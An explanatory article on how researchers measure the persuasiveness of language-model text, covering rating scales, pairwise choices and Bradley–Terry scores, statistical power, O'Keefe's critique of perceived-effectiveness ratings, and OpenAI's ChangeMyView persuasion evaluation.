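# Perceived persuasiveness and other proxy measures of persuasion by language models

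## What is a proxy measure of persuasion, and why do researchers use one?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, favour or do by appealing to their judgement. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines it as influence that works through a person's cognitive or decision-making processes and that the person could in principle resist. This definition excludes force but includes both honest argument and manipulation. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write persuasive text cheaply and in any quantity, and since 2022 a field of research has developed on how well that text persuades. *I understand your perspective* (2026) notes that much of this research concerns how persuasive people perceive the text to be. This perception is a proxy measure, which is something researchers record in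 place of a change in attitude or behaviour and treat as a sign of that change.

People can rate a message as persuasive without it changing what they expect to do. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, recruited 480 Americans who smoked at least five cigarettes a day and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups read a 500-word text, written by ChatGPT, on lesser-known harms of smoking such as blindness, hip fractures and gum disease. The tone was either sombre or humorous, and an introduction credited the text to either human experts or an AI. The fifth group read a ChatGPT essay on how the tobacco plant grows. Everyone then rated their text on a nine-item scale with statements such as "The message is convincing". All four stop-smoking groups gave clearly higher ratings than the group that read the plant essay. But the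 five groups gave similar answers when asked how likely they were to try to quit, and to succeed, in the next six months.

The humorous texts did worst, leaving readers no more convinced than the control group that smoking would give them these diseases. The sombre texts did raise that belief. But readers scored the two kinds of text about equally, so a campaign manager who looked only at the scores would have had no good reason to choose the sombre texts.

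The case has two weaknesses. An essay on botany isn't meant to persuade anyone, so its low score is unsurprising. And with roughly 96 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was at least about 0.7 points on the seven-point quitting scale, or 0.4 standard deviations. Most single messages have a much smaller effect. The experiment may well have missed a small effect on quitting, even though its 480 participants were plenty to detect a difference in ratings. Proxies are popular in large part because they can show differences with fewer participants.

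### What counts as a change of mind

Researchers distinguish between beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A belief is something a person accepts as true, for instance that smoking can cause blindness. An attitude is an evaluation for or against something. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), following older social psychology, defines attitude change as a shift in the direction or strength of a person's evaluation of an object, idea or policy. LLM studies usually measure attitude as support for a position on a numbered scale. An intention is what the person expects to do, and behaviour is what the person does. Any of these can change without the next one changing. For example, many smokers accept the risks and wish they did not smoke, but continue to smoke.

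In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024, revised to cover work up to October 2025), Noels, Rogiers and colleagues count changes in belief, attitude, and intention or action as direct evidence of persuasion. They rank real choices above stated intentions because people's answers about hypothetical cases can be a poor guide to what they do.

To know whether a message changed people's attitudes, researchers need to estimate what those attitudes would have been without it, usually by using a randomised control group. In one of the experiments that Noels and colleagues describe, Goldstein and co-workers tested propaganda articles written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Among people who saw no article, 24.4% agreed with the article's thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who read the GPT-3 version. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups were alike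 on average in everything else, so the 19-point gap estimates the persuasive effect, which is the average attitude change that the message causes. The gap doesn't show which readers would have agreed anyway.

The other method is to ask the same people before and after. Durmus and colleagues had participants rate their position on a social issue from 1 to 7, read a short argument, and rate it again. Comparing each person's two answers removes much of the noise that comes from people starting with different views. The drawback is that answers can drift even without an argument. Suppose support among readers rises from 52 to 57 on a 100-point scale, while support in a group that read nothing rises from 52 to 54. The persuasive effect is 3 points, but a study without the second group would have reported 5. The strongest designs therefore combine both methods. The experiments in *Testing theories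 of political persuasion using AI* did this, and most of their AI messages and conversations moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points more than the control conditions did.

According to *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, researchers have often avoided asking people the same question before and after a message in a single survey. They worry that the first question might prime people for the message, make them feel they should stay consistent with their first answer, or let them guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

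### Four families of proxy

Anything short of these outcomes is a proxy. Noels and colleagues name four common kinds.

Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive an audience judges a message to be. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate a message or to choose the more persuasive of two texts. Karinshak and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate pro-vaccination messages, and people rated those written by GPT-3 as more persuasive and better argued than official ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Health communication researchers call the same thing perceived message effectiveness, which the nine-item scale in the smoking experiment measures.

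Source credibility is how expert, honest and trustworthy the audience thinks the author is. Chang and colleagues also measured this, using six pairs of opposites such as "informed–uninformed" and "honest–dishonest". Smokers rated the source 5.85 out of 7 when it was labelled as experts and 5.49 when it was labelled as AI. This difference was statistically significant, but the label had no detectable effect on their beliefs about risk or their plans to quit.

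Detection accuracy is how often people correctly identify a text as AI-written or as false. In an early study, Spitale and colleagues showed people social media posts and asked whether each was written by an AI and whether it was false. Participants could not reliably tell the AI's posts from human ones, and GPT-written falsehoods fooled them slightly more often than human-written falsehoods. Researchers who use detection accuracy as a proxy for persuasion assume that people resist a text less when they don't notice that it is AI-written or false.

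The last family of proxies assesses the text without asking readers. Researchers measure text features, such as readability, emotional wording or moral language, or they ask a language model for a score. Carrasco-Farre compared arguments by Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, with human arguments and found that the model's had more complex grammar and more moral language. Meguellati used an LLM-based detector to pick out "highly persuasive" election advertisements.

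The survey's sections do not quite match this list of four. Noels and colleagues put source credibility under the heading "Perceived Effectiveness", along with ratings of the message, and their summary table has one column for both. Anyone who uses the table to count studies of perceived effectiveness will also count studies that measured trust in the author. The two are worth separating because a reader can think highly of an argument but poorly of its author, or the reverse. The survey also leaves out papers that measured only text features or the detection of AI text, so it understates how much such work exists.

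According to the survey, high proxy scores can accompany successful persuasion, but a message may score well on every proxy without changing any attitude or behaviour. For example, a participant may find a chatbot friendly and knowledgeable but remain unconvinced.

### What a proxy saves

Why then use them? Mostly because attitude change is expensive to measure, and the expense follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two messages raises support for a policy more. Support runs from 0 to 100, people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the true difference between the messages is 3 points. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding the difference that exists (the power). The number of people needed for each message is

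n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 3² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The test takes about 3,140 people for a single pair of messages. Because the difference enters as a square, halving it quadruples the sample, and a difference of 1 point would take more than 14,000 people per message.

Three points is a reasonable difference to plan for. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing a message, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side. The typical difference in persuasiveness was a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to 6 points on the scale above, which takes some 390 people per message to detect. Real campaign material can differ by much less. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024),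 in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the election, and the standard deviation of true effects across advertisements was only 0.3 to 1.5 points. Detecting a 1.5-point difference between two advertisements on a yes-or-no vote question takes about 17,400 people per advertisement. The estimates from Hewitt and colleagues probably deserve more weight when comparing finished messages, because they used the testing platform's complete archive and so did not depend on which results had been published.

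Also asking the question before the message reduces the number of people needed. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the number falls from 1,570 to about 565, which is still a lot for one message.

Ratings seem to require fewer participants than measuring attitude change. On the five-point scale of the smoking experiment, individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, so the average of just 36 readers would be accurate to within about 0.3 points, and computing it requires no control group. One person can also rate many messages in a sitting, which cancels out some people's habit of scoring everything high. When measuring attitude change, a person whose attitude one message has already shifted is no longer a fresh subject for the next.

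A stable average rating for one message does not guarantee a reliable ranking of two. The formula above applies to ratings as well as attitudes, so if two messages' ratings differ by a tenth of a standard deviation and different people rate each message, the researcher again needs 1,570 raters per message. In practice, ratings require fewer people because each rater can compare several messages, and because texts often differ more in how persuasive they seem than in their effects on people. In the smoking experiment, which text people read accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings but only 0.5% of the variation in intentions to quit.

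Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) used both ratings and experiments in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they had 1,596 people rate 56 messages that urged the public to stay at home, with each person rating ten. They then needed 3,719 people, in three experiments, to test how the four best-rated messages and a plain public health notice affected intentions. Even so, they planned the first experiment to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, three times as large as the 3-point difference above.

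Testing all 56 messages in an experiment of the size calculated above would take about 88,000 people. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, assume a cost of $0.75 per respondent from an ordinary online panel. At that price, the full experiment would cost about $66,000 and the rating study about $1,200. Text features and model scores cost almost nothing. LLMs make the problem worse because anyone can now generate hundreds of variants of a message in an afternoon, and almost all the expense is in recruiting people to test them. A cheaper measure is a real saving only if it identifies the messages that work.

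### Why attitude change can stand in for behaviour

Attitude change is also a proxy. Health campaigns want people to stop smoking and parties want votes, so neither has much use for an attitude score. Attitude change is justified as the yardstick only because there is evidence that it is a good proxy for behaviour.

*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) draws on 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and compares how the versions in each study did on different outcomes. The versions' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tappin and Hewitt report that the version that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%), where chance would give 50%. The version that did better on intentions also did better on behaviour in 102 of 109 (94%). Intentions are therefore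 the better proxy when a study can ask about them, and O'Keefe recommends them for pretesting messages because measuring behaviour at that stage is usually impractical.

These figures concern which of two messages is better. They don't measure how much a shift in attitude changes behaviour, and a message that adds 3 points of support may add far fewer votes or vaccinations. They also don't show whether the better message in a survey is still better outside it, where people scroll past and aren't paid to read. Tappin and Hewitt put the correlation between messages' effects in surveys and in the field at about 0.5, with a pessimistic value of 0.2 and an optimistic value of 0.8, and they call the evidence thin.

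The only public health study found to have tested the same messages in both a survey and the field used four texts inviting people to book a COVID-19 vaccination. Texts with a video did better in the survey, while texts whose wording gave people a sense of owning the vaccine did better in the field. The text with both features came top in the survey and close to the top in the field. A health service relying on the survey would have chosen one of the better messages, but would have wrongly concluded that adding a video made texts more effective.

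## How is perceived persuasiveness measured?

Researchers measure perceived persuasiveness by asking people to rate a message on a scale, choose the better of two texts, rank several texts, or click on the one they prefer. The wording of the question matters as much as the format. A reader can find a leaflet clear and believable, feel unmoved by it, and still expect it to persuade someone else. Separate questions about these three reactions would produce three different scores, and a researcher could report any of them as the leaflet's perceived persuasiveness.

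### Rating scales

A short scale from the University of North Carolina has three statements. One is "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke", and the other two are about whether the message makes the reader worry about their health and find smoking unpleasant. People score each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher adds up the three answers. *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* (Tripp, Strickland and colleagues, 2021) used the scale with 512 American daily smokers, who read either one of four kinds of smoking warning or, in the control group, a message about television. The warnings scored 1.9 to 2.5 standard deviations above the control message, but a message about television gives people little reason to agree with the statements, so the comparison between warnings is more useful. Warnings about long-term harms scored a third of a standard deviation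 higher than those about short-term harms, though they also described worse harms, so the time frame may not be the reason.

All three statements contain the word "me", so smokers report how the message affects them. The nine-item scale in Chang and colleagues' smoking experiment, however, included "The message is convincing", which does not specify who is convinced.

Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, used one questionnaire to ask about both a message and its effect on the reader. They showed each of 3,001 Australian drinkers one of three messages, such as "Keep count of your drinks", and asked how far they agreed with six statements about it. Average agreement was 4.26 out of 5 for "is easy to understand", 3.23 for "motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink", and 2.86 for "makes me feel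 concerned about my drinking". Ratings of how easy the message was to understand and how concerned it made drinkers feel were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

The team then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Four statements about the reader's own reaction formed one group, which they called effect perceptions. "Is easy to understand" and "is believable" formed another, called message perceptions. The second group is less certain because it has only two statements, and believability also correlated somewhat with the effect statements (0.16 to 0.33). But clarity and effect differ enough that averaging all six answers can be misleading, because a clear but dull message could score as high as an unsettling one.

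### Persuasive to whom?

Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, studied ratings by 155 students and 100 members of the public. They also found that the ratings had two parts, an overall judgement of the message's impact and judgements of its specific attributes. In their data the two were so closely related that a single underlying judgement might explain both, which gives some support for reporting one total score.

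They also looked at the referent, the person or group a rater has in mind when judging a message. Most raters had more than one in mind, and their choice varied with the message. The more referents raters considered, the higher they scored the message. A message could therefore score higher because it brings more kinds of people to mind. *On the Conceptual Ambiguity Surrounding Perceived Message Effectiveness* (Yzer, LoRusso and Nagler, 2015) addresses the problem that the term can stand for different judgements.

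Studies of persuasion mix up at least four questions:

| Question | Example of wording | What a high score is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message well made? | "is easy to understand" (Jongenelis and colleagues) | Readers can follow it and think it competent |
| Does it persuade me? | "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke" (Tripp and colleagues) | Readers believe that it affects them |
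| Would it persuade others? | "Which of the messages is more likely to change the opinion holder's view?" (*I understand your perspective*) | Readers predict that it would work on someone else |
| Do I agree with it? | "Do you agree with this message?" (*I understand your perspective*) | Readers share its position, perhaps from before they read it |

The experiment in *I understand your perspective* is useful because participants answered the last two questions separately. It used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Forty US residents read 100 posts between them, and three people judged each post. With each post they saw two replies, one by a human that had earned a delta and one by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They said whether they agreed with each text, then chose the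 reply more likely to change the poster's view. The majority chose the GPT-3.5 reply for 83 of the 100 posts.

Raters' agreement with the replies affected their choices. When most raters agreed with only the GPT-3.5 reply, they chose it in 31 of 33 cases, and when they agreed with only the human reply, they chose GPT-3.5's in 3 of 9. But agreement doesn't fully explain their choices, because they also chose GPT-3.5's reply in 49 of the 58 cases where they agreed with both replies or with neither. Every human reply in the test had already changed the poster's mind, but no poster saw the GPT-3.5 reply, so nobody can check whether raters were right to predict, in 83% of cases, that it would be more persuasive.

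### Choosing, ranking and clicking

Many people find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than whether an argument deserves a 4 or a 5. For this reason, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, showed pairs of arguments about climate change to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked which was more convincing. Asking people to choose also avoids the problem that some people score everything higher than others do.

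People can also rank more than two texts. A ranking of four texts shows which one the person placed higher in each of the six possible pairs. A click on one of four texts settles only three of those pairs, because it doesn't show how the person would order the other three texts. Noels and colleagues describe a marketing study in which Meguellati and co-workers showed people four advertisements, some by an AI and some by humans, and recorded which one each person clicked on. If people clicked at random, each advertisement would get 25% of the clicks, so a higher share is evidence that an advertisement attracts more interest than the other three. It is weak evidence about sales, because someone can click on the most appealing advertisement without wanting the product.

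### From choices to scores

To turn many choices between pairs into one score per message, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each message a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the probability of message i beating message j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two strengths. Suppose that 60 readers compare each pair among three messages. A beats B 40 times, B beats C 40 times, and A beats C 48 times. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly:

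- A against B: 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3, or 40 wins out of 60
- B against C: 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3, or 40 wins out of 60
- A against C: 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5, or 48 wins out of 60

Real choices rarely fit this well. If A had beaten C only 40 times, the first two results would imply that A is four times as strong as C, but the third would imply that it is only twice as strong. Researchers then choose the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In this example, the strengths are about 2.5 for A, 1.6 for B and 1 for C. They predict 37 wins for A over B, 37 for B over C and 43 for A over C. Each prediction is slightly off, but each message's predicted total number of wins matches the observed total.

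Only the ratios between strengths matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would fit as well as 4, 2 and 1. The scores therefore have no zero point, and three messages that persuade nobody can get the same strengths as three that persuade thousands. The scores also depend on how consistently readers prefer one message rather than how much they prefer it. If all 60 readers found A slightly better than B, A would win every comparison and get an overwhelmingly higher score.

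Breum and colleagues estimated the persuasive strength of kinds of argument rather than single messages. They had Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, write arguments of different kinds, such as those that offered facts or expressed trust or emotional support. Ten workers compared the persuasiveness of each pair of arguments, and arguments rich in facts did clearly better. But the published strengths use only the pairs on which at least 80% of workers agreed. Excluding pairs that divided the workers makes their preferences look more one-sided, so the published gaps between kinds of argument are probably too large.

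The method can be used no matter who makes the choices. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) apply the same model to choices made by LLMs.

### What people were asked about AI text

Besides source credibility, Noels and colleagues distinguish two types of perception measure for AI text. Agreement-aligned judgements record whether the reader sides with a message, and include both "How much do you agree with the claim?" and "Which of these two arguments is more convincing?" Message-level judgements record how strong or well argued the reader thinks a message is, regardless of the reader's own view. The distinction is sound, but the survey puts choices between two texts in the first type even when raters were told to judge something other than agreement.

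In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) built a dataset of 2,697 pairs of short texts. Each pair had an original, such as a headline, a remark from a presidential debate or an appeal for a charity, and a rewrite by GPT-4, Llama 3 or Mixtral, which was told to make it sound more or less persuasive. Three people judged each pair, choosing the text with more persuasive language and rating the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The survey counts this as agreement-aligned, but the guide for raters told them to judge whether the text was trying to persuade, not whether it persuaded them. A shrill headline could therefore get the top score even if it put off every reader.

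The researchers converted the answers into numbers from −3 to 3, with no zero because raters had to pick a side, and averaged the three raters' scores. An average near zero could mean either that the texts were similarly persuasive or that the raters disagreed. For example, scores of 3, −1 and −2 average to zero even though one rater saw a large difference. Only eighteen raters, all native English speakers with arts or humanities degrees, made the judgements, and one of them completed 24 of the roughly 90 batches, more than a quarter of the total.

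Using a scoring model trained on these ratings, Pauli and colleagues found that all five LLMs they tested could raise or lower the amount of persuasive language on request. Llama 3 used much more of it when told to write as a tabloid journalist than as a journalist for a scientific magazine. These findings are about style, which is all the researchers set out to measure. The dataset is somewhat circular even as a test of style, because the researchers recommended emotional appeals, loaded language, name labelling and exaggeration in their instructions to the LLMs, then told raters to look for the same devices. High scores therefore show that LLMs can add these devices and that trained readers can spot them. Length also affects the scores, as GPT-4's rewrites scored higher when the researchers stopped asking it to keep to the original length.

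Studies of health messages have mostly measured perceived quality. According to Noels and colleagues, Lim and Schmälzle used Bloom, an open-source model from 2022, to write tweets about taking folic acid in pregnancy, and evaluators rated them clearer and better than human messages that many people had retweeted. In another experiment, participants rated unlabeled AI messages against vaping above human tweets, and labeling messages "AI-generated" lowered their scores slightly and narrowed the gap. The folic acid result is evidence that an LLM can write a clear health tweet. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, partly because the human tweets were known to have spread widely but not to have changed whether anyone took folic acid.

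According to the survey, El Baff and colleagues had LLMs rewrite political arguments already classed as ineffective, using styles meant to appeal to liberals or conservatives. Evaluators then rated how effective and clear each version was, and the rewrites scored consistently higher than the originals. This supports using an LLM to improve how evaluators rate a weak argument. It doesn't show that rewriting would help a good argument, which has less room for improvement.

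Palmer and Spirling came closer to comparing persuaders directly. They collected arguments for and against positions in US politics from crowd workers and an open-source LLM, selected usable ones, and asked other crowd workers to judge which were stronger. Judges were randomly assigned to be told who had written each argument or not. Those who weren't told chose the LLM's arguments at least as often as the humans', while those who were told leaned towards the humans'. The first result supports the view that the LLM's selected arguments were as strong as those of ordinary crowd workers, who are probably less practised than campaign professionals. The second shows that judges can be influenced by who wrote a text as well as by what it says.

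### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

Ratings like these once informed decisions about releasing AI models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, originally included persuasion as a risk category, rated low, medium, high or critical. In the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) stated that it could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

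In one persuasion test, OpenAI had its models write replies to posts from ChangeMyView, and human evaluators rated how persuasive these and human replies were. The evaluators had not written the posts, so the test measured what third parties thought of a reply. It did not use the delta, the forum's own sign that a reply succeeded.

OpenAI reported the result as a percentile, which it defined as the probability that evaluators would consider a model's reply more persuasive than a randomly selected human reply. o1 and three other OpenAI models scored about 80–90%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores mean that the typical AI reply was four to nine times as strong as the typical human one. OpenAI considered only scores above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman, and none of the models reached that level. It rated o1's persuasion risk as medium, reasoning that the model wrote about as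 persuasively as humans but did not outperform the best human writers.

This percentile ranks a model's replies against human ones and is not a success rate, so a model at the 90th percentile may have changed no minds. Its meaning also depends on which human replies the researchers use for comparison. In the ChangeMyView data behind *I understand your perspective*, only 7,254 of about 865,000 comments, or 0.8%, counted as having changed the poster's view. A model could therefore beat 90% of ordinary comments from the forum without matching any that changed the poster's view. Comparing the model with only the successful replies would be a much harder test, though the result would still depend on evaluators' opinions.

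OpenAI also had people compare politically persuasive texts from different generations of its models. It ran both human tests on a nearly finished version of o3-mini, a smaller model from January 2025. The *o3 mini system card* treats the results as valid for the released model because the later changes were small.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under the Preparedness Framework, so a high persuasion score no longer blocks a release under the framework. The remaining categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now deals with persuasion mainly by investigating misuse and by setting rules on how its models should behave and what customers may use them for, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying.

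## Do higher-rated messages change more minds?

Choosing a message by its ratings assumes that higher-rated messages change more minds. The usual evidence is that people who rate a message highly also tend to have more favourable attitudes or behaviour. But a campaign manager choosing between two leaflets needs to know whether ratings and effects are correlated across messages, not across people. Researchers have often called both a correlation between perceived and actual effectiveness, so they are easy to confuse.

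### Correlations between people

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 cases in which researchers had recorded both people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. The average individual-level correlation was .41, meaning that people who gave higher ratings tended to have more favourable attitudes.

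The figure is corrected for attenuation, the tendency of imprecise scales to make a correlation look weaker than it is. If both scales had a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores was real and the rest was measurement error, the uncorrected correlation would be about .33. The strength of the correlation also seemed to depend on features of the studies, but the features that mattered varied with the method of analysis.

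Noar and three co-workers later pooled six studies of anti-smoking messages that followed the same people over time. Ratings correlated at .26 with intentions to quit and at .20 with quitting behaviour. These studies are a harder test than a single questionnaire, because people rated the messages first and reported on their smoking later. Ratings and quitting shared about 4% of their variation (the square of the correlation), compared with about 17% for ratings and attitudes in the first review.

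Both teams concluded that ratings are somewhat useful for judging how well messages will work. O'Keefe argued in 2020 that no individual-level correlation, however strong, can support that conclusion.

### Why they cannot rank messages

O'Keefe's argument is based on a made-up example in which three messages each have four readers. Each reader gives their message a rating and has an outcome, such as a score for intending to quit.

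| Message | Ratings by its four readers | Outcomes for the same readers | Average rating | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 63 | 67 |

Across all 12 readers, ratings and outcomes correlate at .96, so the ratings predict very well which readers will end up keenest to quit. But the three messages rank in exactly the opposite order on the two measures, and the message-level correlation is −1. A manager who chose message A for its ratings would have chosen the worst of the three.

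This can happen because a correlation across all readers combines two separate relationships. When each message has the same number of readers, the relationships combine like this:

r(people) = r(within) × √((1 − a)(1 − b)) + r(messages) × √(ab)

Here r(within) is the correlation among people who read the same message, and r(messages) is the correlation between the messages' average ratings and average outcomes. The share of the variation in ratings that lies between messages is a, and b is the corresponding share for outcomes. In O'Keefe's example both shares are about 2%, so the messages' perfectly reversed ranking subtracts only 0.02, and the formula gives 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

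Real data can be just as lopsided. In the smoking experiment by Chang and colleagues, the shares were 10% for ratings and 0.5% for intentions to quit, so √(ab) is 0.022. If the ratings had ranked the texts' effects perfectly, the individual-level correlation would have been 0.02 higher than if the ratings had been useless, and a perfectly backwards ranking would have made it 0.02 lower. No one could detect a difference that small in a correlation of .41, so the correlation can't show how well the ratings rank messages.

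O'Keefe had made the same mistake in a 2018 review, where he wrote that a strong correlation across the pooled readers of two messages was a sign that ratings would rank the messages correctly. Two years later he quoted the passage as a clear example of the error. Some of the studies that people cite in favour of ratings could not have ranked messages by any method. In one study of a campaign for HIV testing, every participant saw the same three advertisements and booklet, so there were no other messages to compare them with. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* describes the error as common in communication research. For example, people who become more absorbed in a story are generally more persuaded by it, and researchers infer that more absorbing stories are more persuasive.

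People who rate messages higher may later differ from people who rate them lower, even if the messages had no effect. *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs, Perceived Harms* comes close to showing this. The trial randomly assigned 569 people aged 18 to 24 in Vermont to see eight messages against vaping or eight about sun protection. People reacted well to the vaping messages, but the messages had no detectable effect on beliefs about vaping, its perceived harms, or behaviour. Yet among those who saw the vaping messages, people who rated them higher were less likely a month later to intend to try cigarettes. Without a comparison group, a researcher might have credited the messages with that difference. The link could also be a fluke, because it came from an exploratory analysis and concerned cigarettes, which the messages were not about.

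O'Keefe's argument is mathematically correct, but it shows only that the two correlations *can* differ. He chose the numbers in his example to make them differ, and in practice the two correlations may usually agree. Whether an individual-level correlation is evidence about messages depends on what causes it. If a message makes a good impression and the impression changes people's minds, messages that make better impressions should usually change more minds. But if smokers who are already close to quitting are also more likely to like anti-smoking advertisements, liking the advertisements would correlate with quitting even if the advertisements had no effect. Comparing messages directly is the better way to settle the question.

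### How often ratings pick the better message

O'Keefe's 2018 review covered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both ratings and persuasive outcomes. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs, which did not differ significantly from the 50% expected by chance.

A rough 95% interval for that figure is

0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 151) = 0.58 ± 0.08

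or about 50% to 66%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent and several pairs can come from one study. So the review leaves room for ratings that are useless and for ratings that are right two times in three.

It helps to convert these percentages into correlations. Suppose that ratings and effects across messages follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that each has a bell-shaped spread and the two are linearly related with correlation r. Take two messages at random. The difference in their ratings and the difference in their effects then also correlate at r, and the ratings pick the better message whenever the two differences have the same sign. The probability of this is

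accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. When r is 0 the accuracy is 50%, and when r is 1 it is 100%. An accuracy of 58% corresponds to r = sin(0.08π), or about .25, and the interval of 50% to 66% corresponds to correlations from 0 to about .48.

A correlation of .25 is somewhat useful, but not very useful when there are only two messages to choose from. Picking the higher-rated of two messages beats picking at random, on average, by 0.56 × the correlation × the standard deviation of the messages' true effects. Hewitt and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points for campaign advertisements, so a campaign using ratings with a correlation of .25 would gain between 0.04 and 0.2 percentage points of vote choice. If it always picked the better advertisement, it would gain between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

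Attitudes and intentions predict behaviour far better. Tappin and Hewitt reported success rates of 82% for attitudes and 94% for intentions, which correspond to correlations of about .84 and .98 by the same formula. The comparison is slightly biased in favour of attitudes and intentions, because researchers usually measure them in the same people whose behaviour they record. If one message happens to get a keener group of readers, it will do better on every outcome. But that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 58% and 94%.

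O'Keefe's review also contains a less favourable figure for ratings. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rank order on ratings and their rank order on outcomes was −.053. This figure is compatible with the 58%, even though an accuracy above one half would be expected to go with a positive correlation, because the two figures weight studies differently. Every pair of messages counts once towards the 58%, so a study with five messages contributes ten pairs and a study with two contributes one. The average correlation gives these studies equal weight, although a study with two messages can only produce a correlation of +1 or −1.

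Ratings can order most pairs of messages correctly even when their average correlation with the messages' effects is close to zero, as four imaginary studies show. Three of the studies compare two messages each. The ratings order the pair correctly in one study (a correlation of +1) and wrongly in the other two (−1 each). The fourth study compares five messages, which rank A, B, C, D, E by rating and B, A, D, C, E by effect. The ratings order 8 of its 10 pairs correctly, and the rank correlation is .8. Across all four studies, the ratings order 9 of 13 pairs correctly, or 69%, but the average correlation is −.05.

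The average of −.053 is also imprecise. If most of the 35 studies had only two messages, its standard error would be about 1/√35, or .17, and the interval would run from roughly −.38 to .28. The average does not prove that ratings are worthless, and it is even weaker evidence that they mislead. Together, the two figures make a strong message-level correlation unlikely for ratings in general, but they cannot distinguish a weak correlation from none.

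### The replies

In one of three replies to O'Keefe's review published in 2018, Noar, Barker and Yzer pointed to the variety of measures and designs in this research and called for more studies. Their point is a good one, because a poor average across different kinds of question could hide one that predicts persuasion well. Researchers could find out by testing, separately for each kind of question, whether the messages rated higher also change more minds. Until they do, the possibility that one kind works is not a reason to trust any particular scale.

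Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that the real-world success of public health campaigns strengthens the case for using ratings to plan them. But a successful campaign shows only how the chosen advertisements did. To credit the ratings, one would also need to know how the rejected advertisements would have done if they had run.

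Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. The best support for this is his earlier study with Bigsby and Seitz, described in the National Communication Association's *Efficient Campaign Evaluation*. More than 1,000 American smokers each watched and rated four anti-smoking advertisements drawn at random from a set of 100. The researchers averaged the roughly 40 ratings that each advertisement received. Smokers who saw advertisements with higher averages afterwards had a stronger desire to quit, to cut down, and to talk to a friend or relative about quitting.

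This design largely avoids the problem that people already inclined to quit may rate every advertisement highly. The advertisements were assigned at random, and each person's own scores made up only about a fortieth of each average. O'Keefe objected, correctly, that the study could not compare single advertisements, because people reported their intentions only after seeing all four. But if people randomly assigned better-rated sets end up more inclined to quit, then better-rated advertisements probably work better on average, even though nobody can say how well any one of them worked. Morgan, Cappella and others later found that average ratings of graphic cigarette warnings also predicted individuals' responses. These two studies are better evidence for ratings than any of the individual-level correlations. Both concern tobacco, however, and the first measured what smokers said they wanted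 or intended minutes after watching.

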